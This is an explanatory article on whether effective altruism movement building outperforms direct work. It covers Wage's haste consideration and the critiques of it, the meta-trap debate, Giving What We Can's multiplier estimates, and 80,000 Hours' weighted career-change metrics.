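# Multiplier arguments and estimates of the value of effective altruism movement building

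## The argument that recruiting beats direct work, and the limits of growth

Members of the effective altruism (EA) movement try to use evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), a post on the philosopher Peter Singer's newsletter, describes tens of thousands of people who have directed $1.4 billion to charities assessed by evaluators such as GiveWell. Members can spend their money and working time on direct work or on movement building. Direct work tackles a problem itself, for example by distributing bednets against malaria or researching a disease, and includes donations that fund such work. Movement building brings people, money or skills into effective altruism through student groups, career advice, conferences and fundraising. Older texts often call it "meta" work. Since at least 2012, members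 have argued over whether the same amount of time or money does more good in movement building than in direct work.

The counterfactual impact of a person or organisation is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. A student group that signs up someone who was about to join anyway has very little counterfactual impact. Average return is total benefit divided by total cost, while marginal return is the benefit of the next dollar. A fundraiser that spends $100,000 and raises $600,000 has an average return of six, yet its next $10,000 might pay for a dinner that raises $5,000. Donors deciding where to give need the marginal figure, but organisations mostly publish the average.

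Someone who gives up direct work in order to recruit does more good only if

R × v × s × c > D

Here R is the number of recruits, v the value of a recruit's career relative to the recruiter's own, s the share who stay, c the share who would not have come anyway, and D the direct work the recruiter gives up, measured in careers. Suppose a person with forty working years spends two of them recruiting and gains one recruit, who is half as effective as the recruiter, has an even chance of staying and an even chance of having come anyway. The left side is then an eighth of a career and the right side a twentieth, so recruiting is worth 2.5 times the direct work given up. It would be worth less than the direct work if finding one such recruit took more than five years.

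The share c has to be measured among the recruits who stay, because keen people are likely both to stay and to have come anyway. If five of ten recruits stay, and five of the ten would have come anyway, multiplying the shares gives a gain of two and a half people. But if the five who stay are the same five who would have come anyway, the recruiter has gained nobody. When the calculation is about money instead of people, the left side becomes the giving multiplier (the dollars an organisation causes to reach highly effective charities for each dollar it spends), and the threshold is one.

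### The haste consideration

In *The haste consideration*, a post for the blog of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Matt Wage (2012) asked how long a person would need, working full-time, to turn one other person into an equally effective altruist. Wage thought that most people who went about it strategically could do it in less than two years. Wage then compared two worlds. In the first, the person does nothing altruistic for two years and spends the rest of life improving the world as much as possible. In the second, the person spends the two years recruiting, wins over someone at least as effective who would otherwise have done nothing altruistic, and never does anything altruistic again. The second world is at least as good as the first because Wage stipulated that the recruit does at least as much good as the recruiter would have.

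Many readers objected that the first world might still be better, because someone who starts in year three could go on to recruit ten others. Wage replied that the recruit, being at least as good at improving the world, would then do something at least as valuable as recruiting ten people. This reply is logically sound, but it requires "at least as effective" to mean that the recruit matches the recruiter at recruiting as well as at everything else. The only remaining empirical claim is the two-year guess, for which Wage offered no data.

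If the guess is right, two years of recruiting now are worth at least as much as all the years that follow, and so more than any later two years. Wage concluded that people choosing a career should pay special attention to how they would spend the next few years, and should count years of study without altruistic output as a major drawback.

The same reasoning applies again two years later, and again two years after that, so each two-year period must be worth about double the next one. Brian Tomasik, in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, expressed this as an annual rate of return r, with N the number of years it takes to create another person like oneself:

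(1 + r)^N = 2

For N = 2, r is √2 − 1, or about 41% a year. A movement that starts with one altruist and grows at that rate has 32 members after ten years, about a million after forty, and 8.6 billion after 66, which is more than the world's population.

Tomasik applied haste reasoning to the past. If activists in 1975 had belonged to a movement growing at 50% a year, one year of their work would have been worth 58 years of work in 1985 and 191,751 years in 2005. He found it hard to believe that one person in his parents' generation mattered as much as almost 200,000 in his own. A founder such as Peter Singer, who helped start the modern Western animal-rights movement, might have mattered nearly that much, but Tomasik thought such cases extremely rare and presumed that the movement would have emerged in some form without Singer.

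### Growth that levels off

Exponential growth can't continue forever, so Tomasik replaced it with an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. His example runs 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36, 46 and then stays at 50 for fifteen more periods. Someone who saw only the first five periods would see growth of nearly 100% a year. The sum over all 23 periods is 884. Starting one year earlier removes the initial 1 and adds another 50 at the end, which raises the sum by 5.5% to 933. The percentage gain depends heavily on how many periods are counted.

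| Years counted | Total | Total if growth starts a year earlier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 | 51 | 82% |
| 10 | 234 | 283 | 21% |
| 23 | 884 | 933 | 5.5% |
| 100 | 4,734 | 4,783 | 1.0% |

The 5.5% measures haste, not the return on recruiting. If the numbers are read as members, one extra recruit at the beginning turns 1 into 2, moves the whole curve forward by a year and adds 49 member-years. When the movement has seven members and is about to gain seven more, an extra recruit moves the curve forward by roughly a seventh of a year and adds about six member-years. At 24 members, an extra recruit adds about two. Recruiting loses value as the movement fills up because c falls. Most of the people a late recruiter reaches would have joined before long anyway.

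In a comment on Wage's post that Tomasik reprints, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of the pledge organisation Giving What We Can, called it "pretty solid and uncontroversial" that movement building could be the most important work at the start of a movement. He thought the case for hurry was more fragile because it depended on how quickly the supply of willing people ran down. If only four people in the world are interested, for example, one can convince them all early or late.

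Even the S-curve may be too optimistic about how movements grow. Tomasik observed that most past movements no longer exist, some because they achieved their goals and many because attention moved elsewhere, as it did with Occupy Wall Street. If a movement will eventually decline, starting it earlier mainly makes it peak sooner. Delay also gives people time to learn which work is most valuable. Tomasik reported that after many years of study, his estimates of how much various options achieve still changed by factors of between 1.5 and 100, and could even change sign, so recruiting in a hurry may direct people to the wrong work.

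He made an exception for a deadline after which influence ends. The deadline he had in mind was the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, which might lock in whatever values prevail at the time. If a movement's influence depends on its size on that date, a one-year head start in the example matters when the date falls in year five (24 members instead of 14) but not in year ten (50 either way). A deadline also leaves a recruit less time to do enough work to justify the effort of recruiting them, and Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* lists the chance to grow resources before the critical period as one advantage of a later date. With the discounts used earlier (half as effective, half staying, half coming anyway), two years of recruiting break even only if the recruit then works for sixteen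 years, so the effort isn't worthwhile if the deadline is less than eighteen years away, however fast the movement grows.

The movement's actual growth fits the S-curve better than Wage's doubling. Ryan Carey's *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, written nine years after Wage's post, put that growth at more than 50% a year around 2010 and about 10% a year in 2018–2020. A movement doubles in 1.7 years at 50%, close to Wage's guess, but takes more than seven years at 10%. Most members do not recruit full time, so these rates don't show how much one dedicated recruiter can achieve. On that question, Carey drew on his own experience. His most effective recruiting had brought in a couple of close friends from high school and some people from a local group, and his later efforts had achieved less than his direct work. A commenter under Wage's original post had expected such a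 decline, calling the people who would join in the next couple of years the lowest-hanging fruit. Carey's rough advice to university students was that the best amount of recruiting might be one full-time month for some and a full-time year for others.

Carey also complained that recruits do not change their minds. The movement had presented itself as a question to answer, yet members became set in their habits, and when leaders moved to what they saw as higher priorities, people objected that the new message did not represent them. A commenter known as AGB replied that this is a reason to recruit, and gave an example. Suppose that in 2015 one year of recruiting yields two years of other people's work on cause P. By 2020 the recruiter has moved to cause Q, which is ten times better, and only a quarter of the recruits have followed. That leaves six months of work on Q, worth five years on P,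 compared with the one year of direct work on P that the recruiter gave up. Adding the year and a half from recruits who stayed with P brings the total to six and a half years. On AGB's method, which ignores those who stayed behind, recruiting is better than direct work as long as more than one recruit in twenty follows.

Carey granted that the reply had changed his model "a lot" and withdrew the point as an objection to haste. He still doubted that recruiting is a good answer to uncertainty, because people who join for cause A seldom move to cause B, and a recruiter who spends the year repeating a message becomes settled in it and has less time to think. The lost thinking time matters because AGB compared recruiting only with a year of work on P, and a year spent finding Q sooner might have been better than either.

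### Pyramid schemes and the meta trap

If recruiting does more good than direct work, then recruiting recruiters seems to do even more, and critics have likened this logic to a pyramid or Ponzi scheme. A Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with later investors' money rather than business profits, while in a pyramid scheme each layer profits from the layer it brings in. The worry about effective altruism is as much about credit as about money. An organisation that reports how many people and dollars it has attracted, and uses those figures to ask for more, can grow for years before anyone checks whether the people and dollars did any good.

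Ord denied that recruiting people to recruit others is a pyramid scheme. Pyramid schemes fail because members take benefits from those below them and the population runs out, whereas members of a movement, he wrote, are working together and pass no private benefits to one another. He compared recruiting to hiring at Google, whose founders would have been foolish to spend all their time coding. But he accepted that people who recruit only recruiters will not get sustained growth, and that a movement is far more persuasive if it spends a large part of its time, "maybe half", on direct work.

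The part about private benefit is weaker than the rest. Movement builders are paid salaries, and some of the money comes from people brought in by movement building. *Consider donating to whoever helped you*, a more recent forum post, encourages new members to give to the community builders who helped them, arguing that funders struggle to tell which efforts succeed. Recruiters would then gain from recruiting, though this would still not be a pyramid scheme because the donors expect no payout.

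In 2015 Peter Hurford, who aimed to give half of his donations to movement building, warned that the movement risked falling into a "meta trap". Rohin Shah (2016), in *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"*, summarised the five failures on Hurford's list. Several steps lie between recruiting someone and any benefit, and if one fails there may be no benefit. Organisations can spread the movement without helping anyone outside it. Donors can use movement building as an excuse for not deciding which problem matters most. The movement can keep postponing direct work. Finally, doing direct work well is sometimes the best way to recruit. GiveWell, for example, grew by producing excellent research, with little attention to outreach.

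Shah, who ran a local EA group and helped coordinate others, thought the movement was unlikely to curl in on itself, since some organisation further down the chain would have to abandon direct work altogether. He worried more that a long chain magnifies errors. If four organisations in a chain each overstate their effect by 50%, the one at the top overstates its final effect about fivefold. Targets can also distort the work. A student group judged on the number of giving pledges might use free food and social pressure to collect pledges from people who soon drop out.

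Shah added other traps, including that several organisations can each claim credit for recruiting the same person, and that the movement might have grown by word of mouth without any of them. He worried most about the gap between average and marginal returns. A charity that distributes bednets spends its next dollar on more bednets, but a movement-building organisation runs many activities, and its next dollar pays for the weakest. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied in the comments that small organisations gain from scale, and Shah conceded that these gains could be much larger than the losses he had described.

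The Life You Can Save, which raises money for other charities, provides some evidence on this point. In a 2020 forum thread on the most common objections to multiplier organisations, a member of its staff reported a giving multiplier of between 9 and 13 from 2016 to 2019, while expenses more than tripled. The average multiplier would have fallen sharply if the extra spending had been nearly useless, but donors recruited in 2016 may still have been giving in 2019, which would make the later spending look more effective than it was. A small donor in the same thread suspected that most of the good came from websites the organisations had already paid for.

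Hurford's warning persuaded some readers to stop funding movement building. Todd (2015), in *Why we need more meta*, thought this was backwards. He estimated that less than 5% of the movement's resources went to meta work, even counting research into priorities and marketing for particular causes, so Hurford's half-and-half split would have meant expanding meta work tenfold. Todd favoured 10–20%. A commenter who added up budgets found $3.2 million for meta work and $62 million for direct work, which agrees with Todd's estimate. However, much of the $62 million came from donors with no tie to the movement, and excluding them raises the meta share.

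In November 2026, Jacobin repeated the charge that the movement funds itself, this time citing larger sums. *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), by Jacob Davis, reports that Coefficient Giving, the movement's dominant grantmaker, gave roughly $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health. Davis sees the risk funding as money passing around a self-selecting community of researchers and activists. But the figures sort grants by cause, and safety research is direct work, so they show little about how much Coefficient Giving spends on recruiting. Davis's conclusion also depends on a separate judgement that nobody currently knows how to make AI safe.

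Under all of these objections, recruits still have some positive value. Josh Morrison (2023), in *If EA Community-Building Could Be Net-Negative, What Follows?*, doubted even that. He thought that FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, would probably not have existed without the movement's institutions. Its fraud did about $8 billion of damage. He put the chance that community building does more harm than good at above 10%. In the inequality, v is an average over recruits whose value varies widely, so one very harmful recruit can outweigh many useful ones. Morrison wanted donors to report movement building separately from front-line spending, and organisations to publish numerical targets for it.

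### Uncertain ratios and the case for paying fundraisers

*multiplier arguments are often flawed*, a forum post of October 2024, is mainly about comparing causes, chiefly animal welfare with global health, although its title suggests an attack on recruiting. Suppose options A and B are each worth either 1 or 1,000 units per dollar, with even odds and independently. The options are identical, so the average of the difference B − A is zero. Yet the average of the ratio B/A is 250.5, which seems an overwhelming reason to switch to B, and the average of A/B is also 250.5, which would equally favour switching back.

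Uncertainty about a cause's value does not weaken the recruiting argument when recruits do what the recruiter would have done. If a fundraiser turns one dollar for bednets into three, the value of a bednet may be very uncertain, but three dollars still buy three times as many. The uncertainty does matter when recruits work on different causes whose relative worth nobody knows. AGB's tenfold advantage for cause Q is open to this objection, since the estimate must also account for the possibility that P is the better cause. The 2024 post's author did not oppose movement building, and gave to Giving What We Can believing that its next dollar would move about ten.

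In *You Should Donate To EA Fundraisers or Community-Builders*, the forum writer Kestrel (2026) makes the most modest version of the present-day case. The post addresses people who already give to GiveWell's top charities and want more money to reach them. It argues that these donors should consider funding professional fundraisers, many of which have multipliers of three or more and unfilled budgets, or local community builders, many of whom can at least match each dollar. The argument requires only that the next dollar given to a fundraiser bring those charities more than one dollar they would not otherwise have received. It does not depend on exponential growth or on anyone recruiting recruiters.

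Effective Altruism Australia replied that in 2025 it had moved $9 for each dollar it spent, or $5 on conservative assumptions. Kestrel gave a multiplier of about 3.5 for One for the World, which recruits donors among students and young professionals. Both figures are averages, and another commenter had assumed that the marginal multiplier must be near one. Coefficient Giving funds both global health charities and fundraisers, the commenter reasoned, and would presumably move money between them until the last dollar did equal good in each. Kestrel answered that Coefficient Giving sets a fixed budget for fundraisers and stops when it runs out, which leaves good fundraisers short of money.

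That does not explain why other rich donors to GiveWell's charities have left the gap open. Kestrel suggested they might be embarrassed, because it looks a little off for a wealthy person to pay someone else to fundraise. The commenter thought that donors might discount future gifts heavily, or that the next dollar spent on fundraising really does raise less than a dollar. A third participant objected to people counting support for their own social circle as part of their 10% giving to charity, and doubted how much of the claimed effect was counterfactual. Kestrel shared some of that doubt and preferred fundraisers who work outside the movement, because committed effective altruists might have given well anyway. Nobody in the exchange had compared the organisations using a common method, and Kestrel asked for someone to do it.

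## Giving What We Can: dollars moved per dollar spent

Giving What We Can, which Ord helped to found, has published estimates of its own giving multiplier since at least 2015. It mainly promotes the 10% Pledge, a public commitment to give at least 10% of income to highly effective charities until retirement. In spring 2015 it reported that each dollar it had spent had already moved about $6 to such charities and that it expected the eventual total to be about $60. By winter that estimate had risen to $103. Critics objected that these figures were averages, and Todd responded by pointing to the gains from scale he described to Shah. In 2015 the oldest pledges were only about six years old, and nobody knew how long people would keep giving.

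Ten years later, Whitfield (2025) estimated a multiplier of 6 in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*. This is a self-assessment, since Whitfield is a researcher at the organisation, but the working spreadsheet and most of the survey analysis are public, so outsiders can change an assumption and see how the result changes.

### What a pledge is worth

Pledges account for about three quarters of the value that Whitfield credits to Giving What We Can. The value of one new 10% Pledge is a product of four numbers:

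recording × effectiveness × counterfactuality × discounted lifetime donations = 1.14 × 0.77 × 0.33 × $53,445 ≈ $15,000

Lifetime donations come from a model of how many pledgers keep logging gifts on the organisation's website. In the first year 59.4% of them do. The share then falls towards a floor of 27.8%, and each year the gap between the two shrinks by 48%:

share recording after t years = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^t

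That gives 44% in the second year, 36% in the third and 30% in the fifth. Those who record any donations give an average of $8,491 a year. Whitfield took this average from people who pledged between 2020 and 2023 and held it constant. New pledgers are about 30, so the sum covers the 35 years until retirement at 65 and comes to $88,199. Discounting later gifts by 3.5% a year, the rate in the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, reduces this to $53,445.

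The curve fits the ten years of data closely, but two thirds of the undiscounted sum and about half of the discounted sum come from later years, which nobody has observed yet. If the 27.8% shrank by 4% a year instead of holding steady, the discounted sum would drop by a third and a pledge would be worth about $10,000. Whitfield recognised this risk but noted that those who stay may give more as they get older, as people who pledged between 2009 and 2012 did.

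The recording coefficient corrects for gifts that pledgers make without logging them. Whitfield asked a sample of pledgers to check their records for 2023 and scaled up the discrepancies. In the most heavily weighted survey, more than half of the upward correction comes from fourteen people who had logged $28,000 between them and said they had given $183,000, so a different sample could easily have produced a different number.

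Gifts from pledgers who log nothing are harder to estimate. About 65% of those who had pledged before 2023 recorded no gift that year. Only a tenth of the non-recorders in the sample answered the survey, and they reported an average of about $4,500 in unlogged gifts. If the other nine tenths had given as much, the records would be missing nearly $25 million for that year alone. Whitfield found this implausible and followed up with fifty of the people who had not replied, all by email and half also on LinkedIn. Six gave a figure, which was zero in every case, and two others said they had given something but named no amount. If these replies are representative, only about 40% of pledgers gave to highly effective charities in 2023. However, six answers are very few, and most people who replied said that they intended to give in future or had no income that year.

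The effectiveness coefficient is the share of pledge donations that goes to charities that Giving What We Can supports, that a trusted evaluator recommends, or that help run the effective-giving field. Among the hundred largest recipients, 91% of the money qualified. In a random sample of thirty smaller recipients, the figure was 52%. Whitfield combined the two, assumed that unlogged gifts were half as likely to qualify, and arrived at 77%. The coefficient counts all qualifying dollars equally, whether they buy bednets or fund pandemic research.

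### What pledgers would have given anyway

The counterfactuality coefficient is based on donors' own accounts. Whitfield asked pledgers roughly what fraction of their pledge donations they would still have made if they had never encountered Giving What We Can. An answer of "about the same amount" scored 0, meaning that the organisation had caused none of the giving. "A bit less" scored 0.25, "roughly half as much" 0.5, "a lot less" 0.75 and "close to none" 0.95. Three people said they would have given more, which scored −1. Whitfield sorted the 244 usable answers into five groups, each representing a fifth of all recorded donations.

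| Donor group | Share of the group's donations covered by replies | Share of giving caused, respondents only | If non-respondents were half as influenced | If a quarter as influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 61% | 41% | 33% | 29% |
| Second | 64% | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| Third | 54% | 60% | 46% | 39% |
| Fourth | 41% | 67% | 47% | 37% |
| Smallest | 26% | 68% | 43% | 30% |
| Average | | 55% | 40% | 33% |

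Whitfield used the 40% as a best guess and the 33% as a conservative one, but acknowledged having no strong reason for choosing a half or a quarter. The average would be about 26% if non-respondents were not influenced at all and 55% if they resembled respondents. A second survey, in which 130 pledgers named the amount they would have given in 2023, produced 38% after the same halving. Whitfield combined these results with a figure of 26% from older surveys to get 37% for ordinary pledgers. The largest donors, who supply about a fifth of the money, credited the organisation with much less, and including them at 14% lowers the overall coefficient to 33%.

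The close agreement between two differently worded surveys is some evidence that the wording didn't skew the answers, but both surveys could share a bias. Everyone who answered had to imagine what they would have done without the organisation, and people who feel warmly towards it may be more likely both to answer and to give it credit. Whitfield would like to check the answers against outside benchmarks in future. The coefficient also leaves out the organisation's effect on where people give, which makes the estimate lower. Among donors without a pledge who said that Giving What We Can had no effect on how much they gave, 77% said it had affected where they gave. Whitfield counts a gift in full when the donor needed both Giving What We Can and GiveWell to make it.

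Whitfield treated very large donors separately. Of the 29 biggest pledgers whom Whitfield approached, 19 replied. The two respondents who gave more than $1 million a year both said that Giving What We Can had not affected how much they gave, so Whitfield excluded all four pledgers at that level from the calculation. Among donors without a pledge, five of the nine largest who could be reached replied, and only one had given more because of Giving What We Can, by about $4,000. Whitfield therefore excluded the non-pledge gifts of anyone who had given $140,000 or more in a year, which removed about $20 million, or 45% of all non-pledge donations.

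### The multiplier of 6, and what happens to staff time

Whitfield estimated the value of pledges for 2023 and 2024 in two ways. The first credits the organisation when someone signs. It multiplies a net gain of 1,347 pledges by their lifetime value and adds $0.8 million for Trial Pledges, which are temporary commitments to give a chosen share of income, for a total of $21.6 million. The second credits the organisation when pledgers donate. It applies the coefficients to the $66.7 million that pledgers recorded in those two years, which gives $19.3 million. Adding the two would count the same gifts twice, so Whitfield averaged them to get $20.4 million. Gifts from people without a pledge add another $7.0 million.

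Staff could also have done some good elsewhere. Whitfield assumed that they would have earned twice their present pay in another job and given half of it away, which makes the good they gave up equal to their present pay. For simplicity, Whitfield treated the organisation's whole budget of $3.9 million as pay. The multiplier is then

($20.4m + $7.0m − $3.9m) / $3.9m = 6.0

Founders Pledge, an organisation that also advises donors and has rated other groups' multipliers, treats labour as a cost and puts it below the line. Recalculating from the same data in that way gives

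($20.4m + $7.0m) / ($3.9m + $3.9m) = 3.5

Giving What We Can does not publish this second figure. The two conventions always agree on whether a multiplier is above or below one, because under both it exceeds one only when the gifts exceed the money and labour combined, but they differ on how far above one it is. A donor who supplies only money, and takes the staff's choice of job as given, has reason to use the 6. The 3.5 is the better guide for a movement deciding where both its money and its people should go, and Whitfield accepted that the convention behind it may make sense for that purpose. Anyone comparing fundraisers, as Kestrel requested, will first have to check which convention each one uses.

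Whitfield also ran a conservative case, setting every chosen input at the value a reasonable sceptic might pick. It assumes that only charities Giving What We Can itself recommends count as effective, that every gift is logged, that the discount rate is 5%, and that staff could have earned four times their pay. A pledge is then worth $5,824 and the multiplier is 0.9. By the test in Giving What We Can's *Our impact*, a multiplier below one would mean that its funders could do more good by giving to the charities directly. Whitfield thought it very unlikely that all the pessimistic inputs would be right at once. The labour assumption accounts for much of the low result, because the same case gives 1.9 with the best-guess labour cost, and several outsiders had told Whitfield that even the best guess overrates what the staff could earn. The multiplier could still be below 0.9, because the conservative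 case keeps the figure of $88,199 for undiscounted lifetime donations, which assumes that the 28% never shrinks.

### Why the figure fell from 30

For 2020–2022 the organisation had reported a multiplier of 30, with a conservative figure of 9. Some of the fall to 6 comes from changes in method. The earlier evaluation had found that the average pledger's giving stayed level or rose over time, because larger gifts from those who stayed made up for those who left. With more data, Whitfield found a decline, and the value of a pledge fell from $24,000 to $15,000. The stricter rule on large donors without a pledge halved the non-pledge figure, although the sums passing through the website had hardly changed. Large pledgers matter less to the comparison because the model described in *GWWC's 2020–2022 impact evaluation (executive summary)* already left out the ten largest when valuing a new pledge.

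The rest of the fall is real. Spending rose from about $760,000 a year to almost $2 million, partly because the team grew and partly because of one-off costs when Giving What We Can separated from its parent organisation, Effective Ventures. New pledges fell from about 1,200 a year to 700. Total spending per new pledge therefore rose from roughly $630 to $2,900.

A rough recalculation separates the causes by applying the newer $15,000 value to the earlier period's 1,200 pledges a year, weighting the two ways of counting pledges equally, and halving the non-pledge figure.

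| Calculation | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 2020–2022, as published | 30 |
| 2020–2022 with the newer methods (recalculated) | about 22 |
| 2023–2024, had costs stayed at the old level (Whitfield) | about 17 |
| 2023–2024, as published | 6 |

By this calculation, the change in method accounts for about a third of the drop, and higher costs account for most of the rest. Costs still account for most of the rest if the steps are taken in the other order. Higher costs then reduce the 22 to about 8, and slower pledging reduces the 8 to 6.

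Whitfield blamed the slower pledging partly on slower growth in the wider movement, and partly on the fact that the organisation made pledges its main focus only in early 2024. New pledges recovered from about 600 in 2023 to 900 in 2024. But if the movement's growth causes pledges to rise and fall, some of the 30 may also be due to the movement. The surveys would account for this only if pledgers know what they would have done had they encountered the movement but not Giving What We Can.

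### The 2025 result and the value of the next dollar

Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* raises the multiplier to 7, with $16 million moved on $2.3 million of spending. New 10% Pledges grew by 24%. The model changed substantially. Attrition was faster than the earlier model assumed, but pledgers who stay give more over time, and these two revisions roughly cancel out. An average pledger still gives about $100,000 over a lifetime, of which $15,000 is effective giving that the organisation caused. The same total now depends on fewer people giving larger sums, so losing one long-standing pledger reduces donations by more than it used to.

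People who take the 10% Pledge after a Trial Pledge are much more likely to stay than other pledgers, which more than doubled the estimated value of a Trial Pledge, to $5,000. It is hard to tell from retention rates alone whether the trial makes people stay or filters out those who would have left. Several donors giving $1 million or more also reported that the organisation affects how much they give, which weakens the earlier case for excluding all donors that large.

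Outsiders who reworked the numbers got higher figures. Grilo (2025), in *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can*, fitted new curves to the amount recorded per pledger for each year's intake from 2009 to 2022. The multiplier for 2023–2024 was 9.2 with a curve that assumes a constant percentage change each year, 8.3 with one that lets that percentage drift, and 8.4 with a blend of the two. Grilo credited all giving at the time of the pledge, so the right comparison is with the 6.3 Whitfield got on the same basis, rather than with 6.0. In Grilo's simplest model, the average pledger records about $4,400 in the tenth year, compared with about $2,400 in Whitfield's.

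The gap comes largely from which pledgers the curves are based on. Grilo gave more weight to intakes with larger donations and longer records, including those of 2009–2012, which Whitfield had excluded as unlike recent recruits. Among people who pledged between 2019 and 2022, recorded giving per person has been falling by 11% to 29% a year. Steep early declines are normal and may level off, but they make it doubtful that the older intakes can predict how much the newer ones will give. The two main curves also explain only 28% and 44% of the variation in the data.

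In *GWWC's Giving Multiplier*, the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) estimated that each additional dollar spent on promoting pledges in 2025 would raise about $13 for GiveWell's top charities, and warned that the uncertainty was high. One difficulty it listed was that earlier pledgers may give differently from later ones, which is also the issue Grilo and Whitfield disagree about. The estimate of 13 is compatible with those of 6 and 7, which are averages over everything GWWC spends, including work that brings in no new pledges. But it is hard to square with Whitfield's expectation that the marginal return is probably lower than the average.

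Giving What We Can has its own rule for when to stop spending. Answering readers' questions in *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, Whitfield (2026) explained that it wants a multiplier of 5 both on average and on additional growth work, such as pledge booths at conferences. Whitfield thought a multiplier of 30 probably meant that good opportunities were going unused. Grilo objected that the same logic applies at 5, because if the last hour at a booth brings in five times what it costs, the organisation should staff the booth for longer, until the last dollar spent brings in only one dollar.

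Whitfield's main answer was that the multiplier weights all effective charities equally, so a donor with firm views about causes should count fewer of the dollars. According to Grilo's figures, about 42% of pledge donations go to effective work on global health, roughly half of what counts as effective overall. The pledge part of the multiplier therefore shrinks by about half for a donor who cares only about global health. That would justify asking for a return of two on the next dollar, but a threshold of five needs further reasons, such as doubt about the survey answers or about giving decades from now.

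Grilo proposed estimating the marginal return from 2026, when spending is due to rise again. If the multiplier for that year is well below 7, the extra money did little. Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* sets a target average of 6. Another commenter pointed out that growth work may take more than a year to produce pledges, and Whitfield agreed. This kind of comparison can settle little, because it gives very different results for past years. Between 2020–2022 and 2023–2024, annual spending rose by $1.2 million while the value moved fell, which would imply a negative marginal return. Between 2023–2024 and 2025, annual spending rose by about $0.3 million and the value moved rose by more than $4 million, which would imply a marginal return of about 12.

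## 80,000 Hours: counting and weighting career changes

80,000 Hours tries to change people's careers, and the value of a career change is harder to measure than the value of a donation. Two donations of $1,000 to the same charity are worth the same, but there is no fixed rate for comparing a physicist who moves into AI safety with a doctor who takes up pandemic research. Someone has to judge their relative value, and can only do so after a delay. In an appendix to its 2018 annual review, 80,000 Hours (2019) estimated that readers took about a year after joining the newsletter to report a change of plan, and that another two years usually passed before staff could confirm a change of the most valuable kind.

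The value of career changes also seems to be heavy-tailed, with a few people accounting for most of it. By the organisation's own ratings, about 1% of the changes it recorded up to 2018 produced roughly two thirds of the total impact. A random sample of 100 changes would have a better than one-in-three chance of missing all of them, so multiplying an average by a headcount, as Whitfield did for pledges, works badly here.

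### Counting changes of plan

At first 80,000 Hours counted anyone whose confidence in pursuing a career path, cause or next step had shifted by 20% or more because of its work. Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) reports 107 such cases by December 2013. But a 20% shift is hard to measure, and the wording technically covered people who had only become more confident in an existing plan.

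80,000 Hours' *New definition of a significant plan change* relied on a survey answer instead. A change counted as significant if a person said 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career path in a way they thought increased their lifetime impact. They had to name the old path and the new one. Changing degree course or starting to give an extra 10% of income counted, but an internship followed by the career the person had always planned did not.

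This made counting easy because it postponed the hard questions of how much the average change was worth and how many changes would have happened anyway. Staff planned to estimate both every year or two. In the meantime, a student who announced an intended career change counted as much as a researcher already at work.

80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes* reports 453 significant plan changes by the end of 2015, at £1,088 of spending per change. Of these, 353 were new that year, compared with 74 in 2014. In October 2015, staff began scoring each change 0.1, 1 or 10 according to how much extra impact they expected from it. The scores for new changes totalled 149 in 2014 and 327 in 2015. The number of new changes nearly quintupled between those years, but their total score little more than doubled because the average score fell from 2.0 to 0.9.

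### Points for impact

80,000 Hours weighted career changes in units called impact-adjusted significant plan changes (IASPCs). A change scored 1 was typically a Giving What We Can pledge by someone with median expected giving. A change scored 10 was one that staff would trade for ten 1s, such as a move to GiveWell.

For 2017, the staff aimed to triple their points while concentrating on changes rated 10, but they dropped the target halfway through the year. The scale did not capture the value of the best changes, which took one to three years to appear, and the planned projects were better suited to producing changes rated 1. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* later listed the target as an error because more thought about plans and metrics would have exposed the problem months earlier, and staff could have started writing for specialists sooner instead of improving general-interest articles.

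80,000 Hours then added ratings of 100 and 1,000. A typical 100 was someone who became an AI strategy researcher at a leading institute, or who had a realistic prospect of earning over $1 million a year to give away. The rating was supposed to reflect both how much better the new career was and how likely the change was to have happened anyway. Often 80,000 Hours had only made a career change happen sooner. Michael Page, for example, had been earning to give in a legal career before he moved into management and later AI policy. He estimated that 80,000 Hours had got him into direct work two years earlier.

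Staff soon decided that the scale was still too flat, and proposed weights of 0.7, 10, 150 and 2,000.

| Rating | Changes recorded by the end of 2018 | Points at face value | Points at the proposed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,986 | 1,986 | 1,390 |
| 10 | 133 | 1,330 | 1,330 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The official totals are slightly lower, at 5,981 and 7,187, because an upgraded change adds only the difference between its ratings and because staff marked down changes that fell through. At face value, the top 21 entries account for about half of the points, and one person accounts for a sixth. At the proposed weights, these shares rise to about two thirds and a quarter.

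An invented example shows how this affects annual figures. Suppose an advice service records 300 changes rated 1, 20 rated 10 and one rated 1,000 in its first year, for a total of 321 changes and 1,500 points. In its second year it records 450 rated 1, 30 rated 10 and none rated 1,000, for a total of 480 changes and 750 points. The count rises by about half, but the points halve because the second year has no top case. If the service had a one-in-three chance of a top case each year, its expected points rose by 30%, from 833 to 1,083.

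Something similar happened in 2018, when points fell from 2,211 to 1,713. The main annual review (80,000 Hours, 2019) attributed the fall chiefly to the lack of another career change rated 1,000, like the one recorded in 2017. Staff had put the chance of another such change at 25–50%. Changes rated 100 rose from two to ten, while those rated 1 fell from 632 to 487, mainly because staff had put less effort into tracking them. They had removed several survey appeals from the website, and the number of people completing an impact survey fell from 6,680 to 3,909.

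The ratings also turned out to be too generous. Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Coefficient Giving, asked some of the people behind the top changes in the 2018 review more detailed questions about what they would have done otherwise. Some of them credited 80,000 Hours with a much smaller role than the review had. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated the organisation's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. When 80,000 Hours re-examined its cases, five changes rated 100 or more failed the new standard.

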